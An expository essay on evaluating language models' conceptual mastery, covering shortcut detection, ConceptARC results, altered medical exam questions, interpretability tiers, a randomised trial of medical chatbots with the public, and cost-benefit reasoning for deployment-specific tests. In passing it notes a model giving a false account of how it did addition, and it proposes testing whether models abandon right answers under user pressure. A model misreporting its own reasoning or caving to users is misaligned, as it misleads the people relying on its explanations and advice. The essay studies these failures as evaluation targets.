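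Examiners can check for this kind of shortcut by hiding the part of the question that requires the concept. The company could remove the payoffs from its tables and ask the model to name the equilibrium anyway. By guessing among four cells, the model should be right about 25% of the time. If it gets 60%, something other than the payoffs is revealing the answers.

This check misses shortcuts that use the payoffs. In the pricing game, each shop can earn 0, 1, 2 or 3, and at the equilibrium each earns 1. A model that looks for the cell where both players get their second-lowest payoff will solve every prisoner's dilemma but fail on most other games. An exam can reveal this shortcut only if it includes other games.

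### One concept in many forms

Odouard and Mitchell therefore proposed that examiners start from a concept and write many questions that use it in different ways. They trained two networks on RAVEN puzzles and tested them on new puzzles about sameness, where something stays constant along each row, and progression, where something increases or decreases:

| | Ordinary RAVEN test | Sameness | Progression |
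|---|---|---|---|
| **MRNet** | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| **SCL** | 89% | 62% | 68% |

For example, both networks solved a puzzle in which the colour stayed constant but failed one in which the number and shape of the objects stayed constant. They still scored well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so they had learned something about both concepts. Odouard and Mitchell designed the new puzzles to be easy for people but didn't test them on anyone, so some of the drop may be because the new puzzles are harder.

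*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to three new grids. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver must keep the lines that point the same way, and in a third, decide whether two halves of a grid match. With three guesses per grid, people averaged 91% across the concepts and GPT-4 averaged 19%.

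Two years later, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3, given the puzzles as text, got 76% right on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people. To check whether o3 had found the intended rules, the researchers asked each model to state its rule along with its answer.

In one puzzle, the grid is a line of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by finding the values that appear least often, sorting them, and taking the second smallest. It could sort colours because the text version represents each colour by a number. This rule fits all the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could make it fail.

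About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and the models could be smaller than reported.

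The opposite also happened, mostly when the models saw the puzzles as pictures:

| Puzzles shown as pictures | Right answers | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Here the score underestimated the models. They often recognised the rule and then drew the wrong grid, sometimes because they had misjudged its size.

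A stated rule doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, as Claude's false account of its own addition showed. But Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked. They also tested directly whether models relied on the numbers, by replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". GPT-5.2's average score on ARC-AGI-1, the older benchmark that inspired ConceptARC, fell from 79% to 65%. Each puzzle's rule stayed the same, so a model that ignored the numbers should have done about as well. Part of the drop could instead be because grids of punctuation marks are harder for a model to read.

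### Newer models

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Eight openly available models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. We can't attribute the whole gap to training on the old puzzles, because the new ones differ in other ways. For instance, the answer to an old counting puzzle is usually a separate bar, while the new ones require stripes drawn over the original grid.

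The study's other result doesn't depend on that comparison. Each new puzzle has ten test grids that all follow the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A model that knew the rule but got 5% of grids wrong by mistake would solve all ten in about 60% of puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B must have made mistakes far more often than that, or used rules that were only partly right. An exam with one question of each kind can't reveal this, so the invented company should ask several of each.

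Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The models had to solve each puzzle and also use its rule in five other ways: write it as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an answer to a starting grid. The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tasks on only 21–58%.

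Part of that drop occurs because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. To find out how much the variety mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five questions of the same type. Variety helped, but asking more questions of the same type would have exposed most of the failures.

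On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. But they generally ran the models at low reasoning effort. They also checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle, and nobody knows how often a person would pass all five tasks.

### Altered exam questions

People who rely on a model's medical exam score face the same problem, because the model may have earned it by learning which option usually goes with which symptoms. To test for this, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). A model that had reasoned its way to the diagnosis should choose the new option, because the diagnosis is no longer listed, while a model that relied on learned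 associations would be more likely to choose one of the others. On 68 questions, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3.

The scores may have dropped because the altered questions are harder for everyone. In the original version, a candidate can compare the options and pick the best. In the altered version, she has to decide that even the best remaining option isn't good enough, and a good doctor might hesitate to rule out a rare disease. DeepSeek-R1's score dropped by only 9 points, which shows that the altered questions were far from impossible, but doctors' scores might drop at least as much. Examiners would have to give doctors both versions to find out.

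They might also find problems with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks about social situations, morality, humour and similar subjects. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. Medical questions have clearer answers than questions about humour, but an examiner who rewrites one can easily make it ambiguous without noticing.

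### Looking inside the model

Altered questions test only behaviour, so researchers have also tried to find out what a model has learned by other means. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model that predicts the paths of planets very accurately. Newton explained these paths with a single law, in which the pull between two bodies is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

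where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the pull falls to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that the way a model extrapolates from a small amount of information shows what it has learned. If the model they tested had learned Newton's law, it should have extrapolated from a little information about forces as the law requires, but it didn't. When they searched for a formula that matched the forces it predicted, the result made no physical sense.

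*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, uses the two men to distinguish predicting what happens next from knowing why. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Someone can predict where a planet will be by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, without any idea of force. A high score on predicting positions, though good evidence of that ability, is therefore very weak evidence that a system understands gravitation.

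The model might contain something like the law and fail to use it in this test. That failure would still matter in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on such tests also did better at new tasks that depended on the same underlying facts. The result is weaker evidence about large language models, which have read what physicists wrote about gravity as well as data about orbits.

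Other researchers examine a network's internal activity directly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such findings to distinguish three tiers of understanding. Their tiers are general, but it is easy to say what each would be for Nash equilibrium:

| Tier | What the model has inside it | For Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual** | A feature that connects many descriptions of one thing | The same feature responds to equilibria in tables, in stories and in other languages |
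| **State of the world** | Connections between features that represent particular facts | It represents the fact that both shops charge the low price |
| **Principled** | A compact mechanism that covers many facts at once | It checks whether any player would gain by switching |

The evidence for the first tier includes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge appears in English, in another language or in a photograph. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge, which shows that the feature affects what Claude writes. Researchers often have weaker evidence. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles in a similar way when they need the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, but they acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses these representations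 to solve the puzzles.

For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then quite suddenly starts to get new ones right. Its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a rule.

They also stress that the higher tiers don't replace the lower ones. A language model can use memorised text, rough rules of thumb and a general method in parallel, so we have to ask which of these produced a particular answer.

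### Similar results from different systems

A related mistake is to assume that two systems work in the same way because they give the same answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ascription fallacy. LAPITHS is a framework for judging claims that a model thinks as people do. The paper's main target is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well in many kinds of experiment, and its makers see it as a candidate for a unified theory of the human mind.

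Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models, which lacked Centaur's special training, a description of one well-known experiment on how people learn from rewards. These models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. So a good match doesn't require Centaur's training and is weak evidence that Centaur has captured how people think.

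The argument would be stronger if the other systems clearly lacked human-like thinking, but they are also language models, and someone who thinks that Centaur works like a mind could say the same of them. Da Pelo and colleagues respond by separately assessing how closely a system's structure resembles human cognition, but a defender of Centaur could dispute that assessment too.

The invented company claims only that its model has mastered a concept, which a model could do without thinking like an economist. But the company can still borrow the method and compare its model with the program that copies textbook solutions, which nobody believes has mastered the concept.

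### Why a heuristic need not disprove mastery

An economist who sees the pricing game will recognise a prisoner's dilemma and answer without checking any cells. She is using a heuristic, a quick rule that works in familiar cases, but nobody would say she hasn't mastered the concept. She can still check the cells one by one, and will if the payoffs look odd.

A model might also have both a heuristic and a better method that it uses when the heuristic fails. If researchers discover that it recognised the pricing game by its familiar numbers, they have learned how it answered that question, but not what it would do if the numbers changed. To show that it hasn't mastered the concept, they would need to find that it has no better method to use when the heuristic fails.

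Having a sound method isn't enough, though, if the model doesn't reliably use it. Suppose it uses the heuristic instead in 40% of the unfamiliar games. A shopkeeper with an unusual market will get bad advice much of the time, even though the model could have worked out the right answer. The best way to find out whether the model is using the heuristic or the concept is to ask questions on which the two give different answers.

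### Five versions of the pricing game

The company can write such questions by changing the pricing game from the opening section in several ways. In the original game, the equilibrium is the bottom right cell of the table, where both shops charge the low price.

**New payoffs.** Both shops now earn 4 if they both charge the high price, and a shop that charges the high price alone earns 2:

| | Shop B: high price | Shop B: low price |
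|---|---|---|
| **Shop A: high price** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Shop A: low price** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each shop now earns more with the high price whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is in the top left cell.

**New order.** This table keeps the original payoffs but lists the low price first. The shops still choose the low price at the equilibrium, but that outcome is now in the top left cell.

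**Misleading labels.** The high price becomes "cheat" and the low price becomes "cooperate". In most textbook versions of the prisoner's dilemma, both players cheat at the equilibrium, but with these labels both cooperate.

**New story.** Two bakeries decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each earns 2. If only one opens, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. If both open, each earns 1. This version has no payoff table. At the equilibrium, both bakeries open.

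Suppose the company does this with 20 games and the model gets nearly all the originals right. What its failures show depends on where they occur and which wrong answers it gives:

| Where the model fails | Its usual wrong answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **New payoffs** | The old equilibrium | It remembers the solution |
| **New order** | The bottom right cell | It relies on position |
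| **Misleading labels** | Both cheat | It relies on the words |
| **New story** | Varies | It can't turn the story into a game, or it can use the concept only in tables |
| **All four** | Varies | It may find any unfamiliar question hard |

The wrong answers are often more informative than the number of failures. Suppose the model gets ten of the games with new payoffs wrong and names the old equilibrium in nine of them. Each table has three wrong cells, so a model picking among them at random would name the old equilibrium about a third of the time. It would name it nine or more times out of ten in only about one in 2,800 such tests.

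If the model fails on the stories, the company should ask it to write out the payoff table before it answers. A wrong table means the model misread the story. If the table is right but the answer is wrong, the model failed to find the equilibrium.

A model that does well on all five versions could still be relying on a heuristic that none of them exposes. In every version, each player has one choice that earns more whatever the other does, so a model that only looks for such choices will always be right. It would fail on matching pennies, where neither player has such a choice. The company therefore needs to vary the starting games as well as the wording. It should also give every version to students. If half the students who solve the original fall for the misleading labels, the company can't treat the same mistake by a model as a sign that it merely memorised the answers.

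## Decide whether to test for a particular deployment

Suppose the invented model solves the altered pricing games as well as the originals. The lecturer who wants a homework checker and the official who wants an auction adviser still have to decide whether the company's results are enough or whether they need tests of their own. People who call for separate tests often combine two claims:

- A test that supports a decision to use a model should sample the tasks of that use.
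- There is no mastery of a concept apart from some use of it.

The first claim is about evidence and the second is about what mastery is. A lifeboat station that recruits a rescue swimmer will test her in cold, rough water, because swimming lengths in a warm pool is poor evidence of how she will cope at sea. The station can do this without denying that there is a general ability to swim. Someone could also accept the second claim and reject the first. An employer might think that people can only drive particular vehicles in particular conditions, and still hire van drivers on the basis of a car licence because licensed drivers rarely crash her vans. Contextualism is only the view that the standard for the word "mastered" varies, so it doesn't settle either claim.

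Johnson's *Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends a view close to the second claim. She argues that a test helps create what it seems to measure, because a language model contains no fixed answers for a tester to find. In 2022, Google's LaMDA model gave very different answers to a question about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

That is a good reason to doubt that LaMDA had a stable opinion about family. Nash equilibrium is different, because whether a cell in a payoff table is an equilibrium doesn't depend on how the question is worded. A model that finds the equilibrium under every wording has an ability that doesn't depend on any one question. The second claim also makes it hard to explain why an improvement in one use sometimes carries over to another. If a model learns to check whether any player would gain by switching, it may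 get better at both homework and auctions, and the obvious explanation is that both draw on the same ability. Some models may have no such shared ability, but tests can investigate that.

### The case for testing each use

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make an influential argument for the first claim in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads Grover outdoors.

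They think benchmarks of general abilities have the same problem. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became a standard measure of whether machines can recognise objects, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) contains a handful of tasks that its makers chose from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing.

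Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks to a general benchmark won't help, and that developers should use benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. But they don't deny that systems can have broad abilities. To study those, they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one of its parts to see what changes.

Their argument works better for some concepts than for others. Nobody can list everything that "language understanding" covers, but the definition of Nash equilibrium specifies a precise set of games, which the company could sample systematically. The museum problem returns when the company says that its model can help shops and governments, because the definition doesn't specify what they will ask.

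Raji and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that the same accuracy can be good enough for one use and dangerous in another. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for identifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom may want at least 99%. The direction of an error can matter too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people how urgently they need a doctor. If the feature understates the urgency, a patient may miss life-saving treatment, while overstating it mainly adds to the demand on health services.

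Branford and Kraft (2026) also argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that power over benchmarks is unequal. A few wealthy institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and the companies that build AI systems benefit from the scores, while most users have to take the results on trust. Most popular language model benchmarks test only English, so a developer gets little credit for improving a model in a smaller language. Branford and Kraft want regulators to require repeated local evaluations for specific uses and to give the people affected a say in them.

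This is a good reason to involve the lecturer and her students in writing the test, but it has no bearing on whether the model's ability is general. Local tests can also be biased. For example, an official who has already decided to buy the model could choose easy auctions to test it on.

In medicine, the same concern led Ahmed Alaa and colleagues to argue in 2025 that developers should check benchmarks for construct validity by comparing them with real clinical data. When they tried this, they reported significant gaps in popular benchmarks. Such a check can show whether exam questions resemble the problems in patients' records, but not what happens when patients ask the questions themselves.

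### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested that in a randomised trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

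The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person was given one or two scenarios, and for each one chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

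The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without any participants:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone: chose the right course of action** | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| **Alone: named a relevant condition** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **In conversation with a participant: named a relevant condition** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming one, by a factor of 1.76, which implies that they did so in at most about 48% of cases. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking among the five options at random.

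The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they worked alone and about 69% of the time in conversation, but people included one in less than 35% of their final answers. The first drop was partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and people added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop was larger, and it happened after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the models at picking out the correct ones.

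The models sometimes gave bad advice as well. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and people who used the models listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But list length can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, where everyone had to give a single answer. The models alone were right 56% of the time on average, while people who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time.

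#### Whether a cheaper test would have predicted the failure

For comparison, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions right, but people who used it on the matching scenario succeeded less than 20% of the time. The benchmark scores barely correlated with people's results.

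The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a course of action, and didn't predict which ones people would find hard when naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the trial can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a developer who relied on the licensing questions or the simulated patients would have been much too optimistic.

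The trial is strong evidence for the first claim about testing, but it doesn't support the second. The models could identify the conditions, but much of that ability was lost when people interacted with them. The invented company's exam has the same limitation because it tests the model alone, while the official would also rely on her own questions and judgement.

Bean and colleagues ran the trial in 2024 with three models that have since been replaced. Newer models may be better at asking patients questions, but the researchers say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores lead to better results with real users. The participants also read about their symptoms instead of feeling them. Good results are possible in some conditions. For example, Google's AMIE diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than doctors did.

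#### Later studies of medical advice

A medical benchmark question presents a case that somebody has already organized, but a patient may give incomplete information because she doesn't know which of her symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by taking a history, asking about the patient's symptoms and past illnesses. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. A company that uses exam scores to support a medical chatbot implies that the chatbot can close this gap, which the exam didn't test.

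A shopkeeper has the same difficulty with Nash equilibrium. She may ask whether to cut her prices without mentioning that the shop across the road always matches them.

More realistic tests don't always produce lower scores. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of testing whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, using exam-style questions and messages written as a patient might write them. Five newer models averaged 63.6% on the exam-style questions and 70.1% on the patient-style messages. Researchers wrote those messages, so the result shows only that the format matters.

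Few studies have measured what people do with a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on people's reports of their own views and chatbot use. When people say they would follow a chatbot's advice, that is weak evidence that they will.

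### The case for general tests

A general-purpose model has no single use that a test could sample. The invented company may sell its model to lecturers, shops and governments, and customers will find new uses after release. The lecturer's students might start asking the homework checker to help them revise. A test that sampled only last year's homework would give little evidence of whether the model explains things well.

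In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) think success at the task may be enough to judge a narrow model, but not one that converses with people on many subjects. For broad models, they propose a profile for each version in each domain that records, for example, whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a right answer. Both results would be useful to the lecturer and the official, who can't get them from a score of 92.

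Separate tests also multiply the cost of marking. At $10 an answer, 50 customers who each test the model on 1,000 questions spend $500,000 in total. Their results are also hard to compare. If one university reports 94% and another 88%, the second may set harder homework. A shared exam costs less and lets a customer compare several models before choosing one.

Another argument for general tests is that we can use a system's abilities to predict its behaviour in situations nobody tested. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) make this argument about awareness, which they define as a system's capacity to take in, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, without claiming anything about whether the system is conscious. AI evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo had suggested testing specialised systems on their tasks and general systems on their abilities. Meertens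 and colleagues reply that many specialised systems also face changing conditions. A delivery robot works among people whose behaviour it can't fully predict. If its makers know only that it completed certain test routes, they have little idea what it will do when something goes wrong.

They still want the tests to suit the system's surroundings. Their method starts with a general ability, such as navigation, and tests it through several tasks adapted to the system. They also describe an experiment in which Lee and colleagues gave warehouse robots information of varying precision about where the boxes were and about faults in their own bodies. The robots with the most precise information of both kinds weren't the most efficient. So a customer who knows what a system can do may still have to try it on the job.

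The more a customer's use varies, the more she needs to know about a model's general abilities. Next year's homework will look much like last year's, so a sample of old sheets is good evidence for the lecturer. The official's next auction may have rules that no country has tried before, and a model that did well on past auctions might fail on it, so she has more reason than the lecturer to care whether the model can work out how bidders would respond to a new rule. But the medical trial shows that she can't rely on that ability alone, because the models in it did well when tested without users but not when people used them.

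### Connecting a score to each use

The American measurement researcher Michael Kane developed an approach that avoids choosing between the two sides. On his view, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. People draw conclusions from its scores and make decisions with them, and each conclusion needs an argument whose steps other people can check. The more ambitious the conclusion, the more evidence it needs. Applied to the invented model's score of 92, the steps look like this:

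| Step | Lecturer | Official |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring: do the marks reflect the quality of the answers?** | Check the answer key | The same |
| **Generalisation: would another exam of this kind give a similar score?** | Probably between 85% and 96%, if the questions were a random sample | The same |
| **Extrapolation: does the score predict performance in actual use?** | Likely for solving games, unknown for reading students' work | Unknown, because companies in an auction don't know each other's payoffs |
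| **Decision: is that performance good enough to act on?** | Depends on the harm from wrong marks | Depends on the money at risk and on what the official does with the advice |

The lecturer and the official can share the first two steps. The last two need separate evidence, which even a very high score can't replace. Critics of general benchmarks can also use the table to make a more precise complaint, that people often go straight from generalisation to the decision.

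Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They recommend starting with the claim, because different claims need different kinds of evidence. A claim about performance on a particular task can be checked fairly directly against that task. A claim that a model can "reason" needs a theory of reasoning and evidence that the test measures reasoning. On this approach, the company could keep its general claim about Nash equilibrium if it had good evidence, but it would need a further argument before recommending the model for auctions.

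Branford and Kraft describe a related proposal by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, who want evaluators to define a vague concept for a stated purpose before they measure it. For example, engineers may want to know whether a model's mathematics is accurate enough for their product, while cognitive scientists may want to compare the model's mathematics with that of humans. The two groups could reasonably use different definitions and tests.

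Official guidance also asks for evidence from conditions close to those of use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) tells organisations to demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to its deployment and to document how far the results generalise. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds suited to their intended purpose. Neither text dismisses general abilities as meaningless or specifies how many homework sheets the lecturer should collect.

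### The homework checker

The lecturer can build her test set from last year's homework. It should include the original scans, with crossings-out and untidy tables, because the model will have to read similar ones. If half of next year's questions are about mixed strategies, half of the test should be too.

She shouldn't choose the students' answers entirely at random. If 20% of them are wrong, a random sample of 400 would include only about 80 wrong answers, a small number for measuring how often the model overlooks a mistake. She could instead take 200 right and 200 wrong answers, then weight the results to match the usual proportions.

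Suppose next year's homework contains 3,000 answers, 600 of them wrong, and the lecturer can set the checker to be lenient or strict. She decides that missing a mistake is five times as bad as marking a right answer wrong, because a student who loses a mark unfairly will probably complain, and the lecturer can correct it, but nobody complains about a mistake the checker missed.

| | Mistakes overlooked | Right answers marked wrong | Accuracy | Total cost |
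|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 60 of 600 | 24 of 2,400 | 97.2% | 5 × 60 + 24 = 324 |
| **Strict** | 12 of 600 | 96 of 2,400 | 96.4% | 5 × 12 + 96 = 156 |

The strict setting is slightly less accurate but costs less than half as much, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put the wrong setting first.

The lecturer may not need a user study if the checker only compares final answers and she reviews the results, but she does need one if it also explains mistakes to students. She could randomly assign half the students to get explanations from the model and half to get them from teaching assistants, then quiz everyone without help. The quiz results would be better evidence than whether students said they liked the explanations. In a small experiment reported in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' medical answers,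 while ten people without medical training rated all three favourably.

### The auction adviser

The results of famous past auctions may have been in the model's training data, so the official can't rely on those auctions to test it. Economists could instead design new auctions, with different numbers of bidders and different rules, and calculate the equilibria.

One item could use the second-price auction described earlier, in which two companies each value the licence at anything from 0 to 90 million and the government expects to receive 30 million. Suppose the government refuses any bid below 45 million. There are three possibilities:

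- With probability 1/2, exactly one company values the licence above 45 million. It wins and pays 45 million.
- With probability 1/4, both do. The winner pays the lower of the two values, which is 60 million on average.
- With probability 1/4, neither does, and nobody buys the licence.

The government can now expect ½ × 45 + ¼ × 60 = 37.5 million, which is 7.5 million more than before. But there is a 25% chance that the licence goes unsold and the public gets no new phone service. A good adviser would ask what the government wants, because that determines whether the minimum bid is a good idea.

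Some test items should therefore leave out an essential fact, so that the right response is to ask for it. A model that is good at reaching verdicts can still be bad at noticing that information is missing. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort reports of patient safety incidents according to a written policy. Some leading openly available models reached the right verdict roughly 75–85% of the time, but their scores for detecting missing information fell as low as 36.5%. Models with medical training did even worse overall, so the official shouldn't assume that a model trained on economics would be a better adviser.

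The lecturer can judge the system by its average over 3,000 answers, but the government holds one big auction every ten years, and a single mistake could cost it tens of millions. The official should therefore look at the worst advice in the test as well as the average.

For the user study, she could follow the design of the medical trial. She would give 60 civil servants a file about an invented auction and ask them to write the rules. Half, chosen at random, would use the model, and the rest would use their normal sources. Economists would then calculate how much money each set of rules should raise. She should also give the file directly to the model. If the model does well alone but the people who use it don't, the problem is in how they work together, and a better model might not solve it.

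### Which results they can share

The lecturer and the official can share the company's checks of the answer key, its search for contamination and the results of the altered pricing games, provided they use the same version of the model with the same tools. If the model names the old equilibrium after the payoffs change, both should worry, because both uses require it to respond to payoffs. If it gets every altered table right, the lecturer learns a lot, but the official learns only that the model has passed an early test.

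They could also share a test of whether the model abandons a right answer when the user objects. A student may insist that her wrong answer is right, and a minister may insist that his favourite auction will raise the most money. But the official doesn't need to know whether the model can read scanned homework, and each of them needs a separate user study and estimate of how serious errors would be.

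### When a test is worth its cost

A separate test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the model is good enough for a use, *G* the gain from using it if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Without a test, a customer can expect *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* if she uses the model and nothing if she doesn't. A perfect test would let her use the model only when it is good enough, so she could expect *pG*. The most she should pay for the test is therefore the smaller of *pG* and (1 − *p*)*L*. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so she should pay less for them.

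Suppose the lecturer is 80% sure the model works, would save $2,000 of marking time if it does, and would lose $2,000 in remarking and complaints if it doesn't. A perfect test is worth 0.2 × $2,000 = $400 to her. At $10 an answer, that would pay for only 40, but her teaching assistants have already marked last year's homework, so she can test the model on 400 answers for very little. She can also rerun the test whenever the company changes the model, as long as she keeps the sheets private.

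The official has much less evidence, so suppose she is only 20% sure the model works. It would save $200,000 in consultants' fees if it works and could lose $20 million if it doesn't, so she shouldn't use it without a test. A perfect test is worth 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 to her, and a study with 60 civil servants and a team of economists may well cost more than that. If so, she should hire the consultants. The company, however, could run the study once and offer the results to 20 governments with similar auctions. If each would pay up to $40,000, the study would be worth running at any cost up to $800,000.
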